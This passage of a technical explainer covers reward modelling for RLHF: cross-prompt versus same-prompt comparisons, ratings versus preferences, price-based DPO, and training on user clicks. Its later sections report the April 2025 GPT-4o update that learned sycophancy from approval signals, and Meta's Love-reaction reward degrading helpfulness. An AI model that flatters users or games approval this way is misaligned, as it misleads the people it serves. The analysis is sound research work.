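The result for middle-ranked answers is puzzling. Each of these answers is typical for its prompt, so q is close to zero and the cross-prompt labels depend almost entirely on b(x). But the test is to choose among answers to one prompt, where b(x) makes no difference.

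A likely explanation is that the same features of the text affect both parts of the reward. If some prompts tend to provoke insults and others don't, a reward model can learn from cross-prompt comparisons that insulting text loses, which also helps it pick the polite answer to a single prompt. In arithmetic, however, if easy multiplications beat hard ones, a reward model may learn that small numbers win, which doesn't help it find the right value of 7,816 × 8,923.

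Fisher information shows how much this matters by measuring how precisely the data determines a parameter, here the weight that turns answer quality into reward. The calculation assumes Bradley-Terry choices and keeps the standard deviation of b at 2. It covers two cases, one where both parts of the reward share a single weight and one where they have separate weights. Each cell gives the information from one cross-prompt comparison relative to that from one same-prompt comparison.

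| Standard deviation of q within a prompt | One weight for both parts | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

With one shared weight, a cross-prompt comparison is worth more than a same-prompt comparison, especially when the answers to a prompt are similar. This matches the experiments. With separate weights, a cross-prompt comparison is worth only half to two-thirds as much as a same-prompt one, even though its label is more likely to be correct. The benefit therefore depends on whether the qualities that make one prompt's answers better than another's also make some answers to the same prompt better than others.

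### What the simulated annotators leave open

The simulations probably favoured shared weights, since the annotators were reward models, which typically use the same weights for every prompt. People's cross-prompt preferences may also depend on things like how pleasant the topic is, which don't indicate which answer to a given prompt is better.

It is also doubtful whether these annotators score answers to different prompts on the same scale. For helpfulness, Sun and colleagues used a public reward model that they attribute to a 2023 paper by Dong and colleagues. For harmlessness, they cite papers with suitable models but don't identify the one they used. If developers trained these models on same-prompt pairs, as is usual, their cross-prompt labels are extrapolations from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

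This limits what the result shows, although it doesn't directly distort the final test, in which the golden model scores answers to the same prompt. A small reward model can learn efficiently from another reward model's cross-prompt scores, but people's judgements might be harder to learn from.

The noise model also uses the same annotator sharpness k for both kinds of comparison, but a person may find it harder to compare a recipe with a legal letter than to compare two recipes. In the example with variances of 2 and 10, the gain in label accuracy disappears if k for cross-prompt comparisons falls below 45% of its same-prompt value.

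Human data from Bansal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the theory holds for people. If it did, two annotators in that example would agree 64% of the time within prompts and 78% across them. In the study, agreement was lower across prompts than within them for summaries, and hardly different for dialogue. The spread of quality in the study may differ from the example, but the theory predicts higher agreement across prompts whenever prompts differ in average quality and sharpness stays the same.

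### Same-prompt training can neglect the prompt

Same-prompt pairs remove b(x), but they don't guarantee that a reward model learns how well an answer fits its prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its own training datasets. They kept each pair of answers but replaced the prompt with randomly chosen others. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values, even though neither answer addressed the new prompt.

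A reward model can lower its training loss by favouring longer or more polished text, whatever the user asked, because a given pair of answers usually appears under only one prompt. For example, if a dog owner asks about feeding a dog carrots, "Yes, in small amounts" is the right answer, but if the owner asks about grapes, the right answer is "No, they are dangerous". A reward model that ignores the question ranks these two answers the same way in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

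To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split the learned reward in a different way:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+r_2(y).$$

The *prompt-free reward* r₂ depends only on the answer, while the *prompt-related reward* r₁ depends on both the prompt and the answer. (The prompt part b(x) from earlier is different from both, because it ignores the answer.)

An obvious way to find r₂ is to average an answer's reward over many prompts, but a single extreme prompt can then dominate. Suppose one answer beats another by 10 under one prompt and loses by 1 under four others. Its average lead is 1.2, although the reward model prefers the other answer in four cases out of five. Mao and colleagues instead choose the prompt-free gap Δr₂ so that what remains favours neither answer on average:

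$$\mathbb E_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

In the example, with all five prompts equally likely, this gives Δr₂ = −0.49, which correctly favours the second answer. The equation comes from conditions on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The prompt-related preference must reveal nothing about the reward model's overall preference between the two answers, while varying as much as possible across the dataset. The equation's left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so binary search can find the solution without training a second model.

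The average should give more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two answers. This is a problem for long answers, which are often far more probable after their own prompt than after any other. Exact weighting would then give almost all the weight to the original prompt, and the whole gap would count as prompt-free.

The training method chooses examples by their prompt-free gap, Δr₂. It divides the pairs in each batch into those with small and large gaps, trains on the pairs with small gaps, and puts the others back for possible use later. A large positive Δr₂ means that the reward model already scores the winner higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen this bias.

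Mao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset. In the first version, the longer answer won 80% of the time. For the second, they took some of the original pairs, added an instruction to the prompt and swapped the winner and loser. The instruction was to give the shortest possible response if the longer answer had originally won, and the longest possible response otherwise. The table gives scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model rates the better of two answers higher, so guessing would score about 50%.

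| Training data | Training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers usually win | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Longer answers usually win | Prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| With reversed pairs added | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| With reversed pairs added | Prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
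| Original pairs only | Ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

(The averages come from the four category scores. For the fourth row, the paper prints 51.6.)

Prioritising improved every category on both datasets. But the averages were close to chance, and on hard chat all five models scored the worse answer higher about 70% of the time. These are weak reward models trained on deliberately distorted data. Mao and colleagues also report that their method beat strong baselines on commonly used datasets, which is more relevant to practice.

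Their finding about QRM-Llama3-8B makes the simulations by Sun and colleagues harder to interpret. If the golden reward models in those simulations also scored mainly the answer's text, comparing answers across prompts would have been little different from comparing answers to the same prompt. The simulations would then have tested cross-prompt training under nearly ideal conditions, rather unlike those in which a person judges whether each answer suits its own prompt.

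Ordinary cross-prompt comparisons are unlikely to fix the neglect either. An answer usually reveals its own topic, so a reward model can learn from the answers alone that temperature conversions beat parking letters. Comparing the same answer under different prompts would be more useful, because r₂(y) would cancel just as b(x) cancels in a same-prompt pair.

The reversed pairs contain the same two answers as the original pairs, but with a different instruction and the opposite winner. Ordinary training on the original and reversed pairs together scored 5.5 points lower than training on the original pairs alone. According to Mao and colleagues, length made the reversed pairs easier to fit, so the reward model learned a general preference for the originally rejected answers.

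## Ratings and comparisons collected on the same answers

Annotators can also rate each answer on a scale, which produces an unpaired label with more than two levels. If they apply the same standard to every prompt, their ratings also capture the prompt-specific constant. For example, a 4 for a parking letter and a 2 for a temperature conversion show that the letter is the better answer. Same-prompt pairs can't show this, but they cancel out differences between strict and lenient annotators. To find out which kind of judgement a model learns more from, researchers need both kinds on the same answers, which few public datasets have.

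### Two kinds of reward model

A *regression reward model* learns to predict the rating itself. If annotators gave answer y a rating of s, training minimises the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 .$$

Once a reward model trained to predict ratings fits them, adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt would increase its prediction error, so the ratings determine that constant. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of two answers to one prompt doesn't change its loss.

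*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings and preferences that Nvidia collected for the same prompts and answers. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and first rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a reason. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as too bad to compare.

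Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues took the three preferences closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The strength of a preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons captured differences too small for a five-point scale.

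But the annotators gave both judgements one after the other, with both answers in view. Someone who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Ratings given side by side are also partly comparisons. The correlation would probably be lower if the ratings came from people who saw only one answer, as users of a product do.

It is also hard to say which kind of judgement was more reliable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. For the preferences, it rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88 in the final data. Most of that rise came from removing annotations and pairs that showed disagreement, which would raise kappa for almost any kind of label.

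### Training on ratings, preferences or both

Annotators also recorded how much better the winner was, with m = 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the value of each version when the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's (Δ = 1) and the annotators called the winner much better (m = 3).

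| Version | Loss | Value for Δ = 1, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 2.13 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | 0.94 |

The margin version pushes the two rewards apart strongly until the gap between them exceeds m. The scaled version has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data and does not require any particular gap.

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their overall scores on RewardBench were:

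| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences scored 0.3 points apart on a benchmark of about 3,000 tasks, which makes them effectively equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences. Combining the two formats raised the score by another 0.7 points. The table has no margins of error, so the evidence for this gain is weaker than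 the evidence for equal performance.

The team raised the combined model's RewardBench score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction of its second stage of training. On 1 October 2024, that was the highest score among more than 140 reward models. A language model trained with the reward model's scores reached 85.0 on Arena-Hard, also the top result on that date. Both rankings are now historical, and by 2026 researchers were describing RewardBench as an early benchmark.

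The two kinds of reward model also differ in what their scores mean. A regression model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every SFT example below 3. The final combined model scored RewardBench answers between −33.5 and 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that such scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other answers to the same prompt. The model's second training stage used only same-prompt pairs, which do not constrain the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The model became slightly better at choosing between answers to the same prompt, but lost the fixed scale that the ratings had provided.

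### Are comparisons more reliable?

An older experiment separated rating from comparing more cleanly. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used 400 sentences from German TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen people compared them in pairs. Some items appeared twice to check whether each person judged them the same way both times.

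The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The team standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If one person rates three translations 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 1, 2 and 3, their standardised ratings are identical.

| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
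|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent people | not reported | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

Participants were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between participants was about the same for both tasks. Standardising the ratings improved agreement on them, but comparisons have no equivalent correction. Participants found comparing slightly easier (5.7 out of ten for ease, against 4.8 for rating), though they struggled when both translations were similarly bad.

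Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of judgement. On new translations, the scores from the model trained on ratings correlated at 0.22 with closeness to a human translation, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. They then used each reward model to train a translation system with reinforcement learning. The system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model.

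Ratings had an advantage here because 800 translations produce 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. Ratings have the same advantage in practice, since an annotator who reads two answers can rate both. The result is some evidence against the common view that people can't give useful absolute scores. But translation is an unusually uniform task, and a five-point scale may work less well for a mixture of recipes, legal letters and computer code.

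### When ratings and rankings conflict

The most widely quoted evidence that ratings and comparisons conflict comes from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected 1-to-7 ratings of single answers and, independently, comparisons between pairs of the same answers. They then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie. The two kinds of judgement disagreed in nearly 60% of cases, both for human annotators and for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

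This sounds as if people usually contradict themselves, but most of the disagreements involve a tie. For the human annotators, the breakdown over 500 comparisons was:

| | Compared as equal | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated the first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated the second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two judgements agreed in 40.6% of cases, and in 45.0% exactly one was a tie. They were opposite in only 14.2% (8.9% for GPT-3.5).

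Ordinary noise could account for much of this disagreement. Bansal, Dang and Grover found 62.7% agreement between people who were all making comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. So switching from one task to the other seems to cause about as much disagreement as asking another person. Both figures are only modestly above the 56% or so expected from unrelated labels with the same mix of ties and preferences.

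Noise may not fully explain why ratings and comparisons disagree. In one example, the people comparing answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the people rating them marked the dense answer down heavily for not following the instructions. Bansal, Dang and Grover think annotators give weight to different qualities in the two tasks, especially when the answers are close.

The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected their tests of trained models. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively.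 The team conclude that each form of evaluation favours models trained on the same form of feedback. The evidence is strong only for comparisons, because the 0.7-point difference under ratings, measured on 553 prompts, could easily be chance.

### AI judges, with one answer or two

Developers now often use a language model as the annotator, and the results can differ greatly depending on whether it compares answers or scores them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge model preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and repeated the judgment. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

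In another test, the four judge models assessed only whether answers followed their formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues see this as a strength of separate scoring, but a judge that gives most answers the same score will also rarely change its ranking, whether or not it is good at ignoring style.

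Other work suggests that separate scores are often too coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie, and that at least one in five repeated ratings differs from the judge's most common score for the same answer.

Direct comparison has the opposite problem, because it can produce a winner when two answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, yet the same judge picked winners when it had to choose, and often picked differently when asked again. The ties that *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* counts as a weakness may sometimes be more accurate than a forced choice.

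Part of the conflict comes from the rating scale. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that a Llama-3.1-70B judge's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons for 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where only one of the two methods gave a tie. They then used a finer scale and averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if a judge puts 60% on a score of 80 and 40% on a score of 90, the answer gets 84. This scoring method and a matching change to the comparisons reduced conflicts to 14.9% of pairs.

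*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts occur mostly on close pairs, which often have little effect on an overall ranking of models. But standard DPO counts a close pair as a full win, so many near-random labels can still affect the result of preference training.

### Which improvement matters more?

Even perfectly reliable same-prompt comparisons don't show how much each improvement is worth. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, for this reason, no algorithm can always use them to pick the model a developer most prefers.

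Two prompts are enough to prove it. Suppose training can reach only two models:

| | "Can my dog eat grapes?" | Parking letter |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Correctly warns that they are dangerous | Clumsy |
| Model 2 | Wrongly calls them safe | Polished |

Suppose Model 1 gives a correct warning about dogs and writes a clumsy letter, while Model 2 gets the warning wrong and writes a polished letter. A pet-health company values the correct warning at 10 and the polished letter at 1, so it prefers Model 1 by 9. A legal-advice company, whose users rarely ask about dogs, values them at 1 and 4, so it prefers Model 2 by 3. Both companies prefer the correct warning to the error and the polished letter to the clumsy one, so their comparisons would be identical. An algorithm given these comparisons and the two models must choose the same model for both companies, which is the wrong choice for one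 of them.

The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences over models are complete (the developer can compare any two), transitive (they contain no cycles), continuous (small changes in a model's probabilities don't suddenly reverse them) and independent (mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which one the developer prefers). Under these conditions, a model's value is the sum over prompts of its average reward, so correcting the grape answer adds the same value whether the letter is good or bad. A developer who judged a model only by its worst answer would violate these conditions, but would still need information about importance.

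Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0 .$$

The prompt-specific constant b(x) does not affect trade-offs, which depend on whether correcting the grape answer is a bigger improvement than polishing the letter. In a cross-prompt comparison, the judge instead decides whether the grape answer is better than the letter. These judgments give the sizes of the improvements only indirectly, through a model such as Bradley-Terry.

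### Why this is compatible with DPO

The derivation of DPO showed that same-prompt pairs are enough to find the best policy. This seems to contradict the theorem because the two results rely on different assumptions about what training can do and what can be learned from the comparisons.

If training could set the answer to each prompt separately and without limit, it could also produce a third model that gives the correct warning and writes the polished letter. Both companies would choose that model, and knowing which answer is better on each prompt would be enough to find it.

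With a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap between two answers matters even on a single prompt. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy gives the better answer a 73% probability when the gap is 1 and 98% when it is 4. If DPO infers the right gap using the Bradley-Terry model, and the language model is flexible enough to reach the best policy on every prompt, training still involves no trade-offs between prompts.

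A real model has limited capacity and shares its weights across prompts, so training may force a choice between Model 1 and Model 2. The right choice depends on how much each improvement is worth, which votes alone don't reliably show.

### Asking for prices

Whitfill and Slocum built a dataset in which annotators say how much they would pay for the better answer. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, at about $15 an hour. The annotators reported that naming a price made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer. Several of them labelled the same small set and agreed about 67% of the time.

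One pair in the dataset contrasts a full answer about data structures with the text "#NAME?", apparently a spreadsheet error, and has a price of 6.34. In another, two accurate answers explain the term "nuclear family", one a little more formally, and the price is 0.13. DPO would count each as one win. The new method, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), instead fits the difference in implicit reward to the price w:

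$$\big(\hat r(x,y')-\hat r(x,y)-w\big)^2 .$$

Here y′ is the better answer, and the partition function cancels as it does in DPO.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training could only adjust the mixture of the two models. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3% (ties counted as right for both). This is good evidence that prices contain information about trade-offs that wins do not, although the test did not train a full language model.

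A second experiment replaced people with a reward model. CDPO trained on the exact reward gaps and DPO only on their direction, and CDPO's average reward was 50% higher. The setup favored CDPO because its labels measured, without noise, the same reward used in the test, so the 50% gain is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The third experiment trained Mistral-7B on the human prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
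|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO loses accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But overall, both models rank answers barely better than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which is only about ten extra wins on 500 queries. The results also depend on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34.0% correctly.

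### Whose money, and whose scale?

Prices are hard to compare across annotators because a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people name high numbers for everything. To adjust for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by that person's standard deviation, much as Kreutzer and colleagues standardised translation ratings. For part of the dataset, they avoid money by giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking annotators to value the others relative to it.

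Standardising works if annotators receive similar mixtures of prompts. Suppose one annotator sees medical questions and gives prices of $10, $20 and $30, while another sees requests for party games and gives prices of $1, $2 and $3. After standardising, the two sets of prices are identical. That is the right correction if the first annotator is richer, but if medical mistakes matter more, it removes the information the prices were meant to provide. Only one person labelled each pair in the training data, so the data can't show which explanation is right for any single pair.

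They also reply that the theorem concerns the preferences of one person, the developer, so it doesn't require weighing rich people against poor ones. That answers the theoretical objection but raises a practical one, because the annotators are not the developer. What a student would pay for a better answer about grapes may be a poor guide to what a pet-health company would pay.

The method also assumes that each extra dollar has the same value to a person, and the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Ordinary rating scales have a more basic problem, since a 4 is not necessarily twice as good as a 2. The scaled loss in HelpSteer2-Preference similarly assumes that "much better" is three times "slightly better". It still improved the reward model, so even a rough measure of preference strength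 can be useful.

### Collecting pairs and using single scores

The format that suits annotators may differ from the one that suits training. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM* (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling), train a judge on same-prompt pairs and then use it to score single answers. In reinforcement learning, a judge that scores answers separately needs only n verdicts to rank n answers to a prompt, while one that compares them two at a time may need n(n − 1)/2. The conference summary of *IRPM* gives the example of 100 answers, which can require nearly 5,000 comparisons.

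The judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one answer, writes a critique and gives a score. It judges the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair separately, four times each. Because it samples its words at random, its scores for the same answer vary. Suppose it gives the preferred answer 8, 7, 5 and 8, with a mean of 7, and the rejected answer 6, 5, 7 and 4, with a mean of 5.5.

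Training rewards each critique and its score by comparing the score with the other answer's mean score. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's mean of 5.5 and −1 otherwise, so 8, 7 and 8 earn +1 and 5 earns −1. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's mean of 7 and −1 otherwise, so 6, 5 and 4 earn +1 and 7 earns −1. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that earned +1 more likely within each answer's group. If annotators called the preferred answer much better, the required gap between a score and the other answer's mean increases by one point.

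Song and colleagues also tried a version whose reward was the Bradley-Terry probability σ(s − s′), averaged over the scores s′ in the other group. Training collapsed because the judge could keep increasing its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even after they were in the right order.

For a comparison on equal data, they trained four judges from Qwen3-32B on about 21,000 human preferences. The table gives accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks.

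| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM, one answer at a time | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise judge, both answers together | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise judge on average, though it does worse on RM-Bench and better on JudgeBench. Some of IRPM's lead over Bradley-Terry comes from the written critiques, since removing them in a smaller model lowered the score by 2.4 points. The dataset consists of preferences and their strengths, unlike the separate ratings in HelpSteer2, so the regression result is not a fair test of ratings.

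Discarding pairs that annotators called only slightly better improved the smaller model by 2.2 points, even though it left less data. In reinforcement learning, IRPM needed 8 judgements per prompt, compared with 32 for one pairwise judge. It took 22 hours longer to train than another pairwise judge but saved 61 hours afterwards. *Think Before You Score* (2026) recommends a similar approach for image generators, training the reward model on pairs and then using it to give single scores.

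These results weaken the case for choosing a data format to match how a developer plans to use the judge. But a single score learned from pairs differs from a rating. Adding 2 to all eight scores in the example would leave every reward unchanged, so training does not ensure that a 7 for a parking letter means the same as a 7 for a temperature conversion. Song and colleagues describe the scores as comparable across different sets of answers, but their explanation of why the method works covers only answers to a fixed prompt. A developer who wants to use the same cut-off score for every prompt would still need some ratings or judged cross-prompt comparisons to set it.

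## Training on users' ratings of single answers

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers absolute labels on real prompts at almost no cost. Users decide whether to click, on which prompts and when, whereas Nvidia made those choices for the ratings in HelpSteer2. In April 2025 OpenAI added such clicks to the training of a widely used model and withdrew the resulting version within days.

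### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

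In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

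This can happen even if the clicks are useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.80 and the flattering one 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer gets 0.78 and the honest one 0.70.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it on that basis. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to earn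 approval in the wrong way.

OpenAI has not published how it turned clicks into a reward, how much weight that reward had, or whether it adjusted for some prompts attracting more approval than others. It also hasn't released results for a version trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. The company says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It is also a little unclear what was new, because in its first explanation OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how it shapes its models. The incident is good evidence that a bad model can please users in a short test, but weaker evidence that training on ratings made the model bad.

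### Which users rate, and when

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This low rate matters mainly because the users who respond are not a random sample. People are more likely to rate an answer when they are annoyed or delighted.

Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they can contest a parking fine, and the model correctly tells them that the fine is valid. If 7,000 find this useful and 1% of them click thumbs-up, the answer gets 70 approvals. If the other 3,000 are annoyed and 5% of them click thumbs-down, it gets 150 rejections. The recorded approval rate is 32%, although 70% of users found the answer useful. Collecting more clicks would make the 32% more precise without correcting the bias. To correct it, a developer needs to find out how likely satisfied and dissatisfied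 users are to click, for example by asking a random sample of users for their opinion.

The timing of a rating also matters, because users judge an answer before they have experienced its consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They found that some users sent personal messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, feeling that the words weren't their own. A thumbs-up on the draft would not have captured that regret.

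A change in which users give ratings can also look like a change in the model. In feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues saw a rise in conversations that might undermine users' judgement. They could not tell whether the model's behaviour had changed or different people had started sending feedback.

### A style that is commoner on easy prompts

Even if every user clicked, approval rates would depend on what people asked. Suppose a model writes some answers in a chatty style and others in a plain one, and uses the chatty style mostly for temperature conversions, which it nearly always gets right. Users then rate 2,000 answers:

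| Prompts | Chatty answers approved | Plain answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature conversions | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Parking letters | 60 of 200 (30%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All prompts | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

Overall, the chatty style leads by 27 points. Within each kind of prompt, though, users approve of the plain style more often, by 5 points for conversions and 10 for letters. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The chatty style looks better only because 80% of its ratings come from easy prompts.

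If every approval pushes a style up by 1 and every rejection pushes it down by 1, the chatty style gets a net push of +560 and the plain style +20. Training would make the model chattier, even though users like the chatty style less on both kinds of prompt. A learned baseline, such as the one in DRO, can correct this. The average approval rate is 0.91 for conversions and 0.38 for letters, and subtracting these from the ratings changes the net pushes to −24 for the chatty style and +24 for the plain one.

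The baseline works here because the table separates the prompts correctly. In a real product, the relevant difference may be harder to see, such as whether a user is starting a conversation or about to leave.

### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, encountered a problem of this kind at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

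Han and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They used a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, and treated the rest as negative examples. They then used the model's predictions as a "Love" reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They fixed the weights of the other two rewards at 0.7 and 0.3 and tested three weights for the Love reward on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

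| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clearly real, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, since its confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score dropped 16% for the version with the larger gain, and safety scores fell somewhat in both versions.

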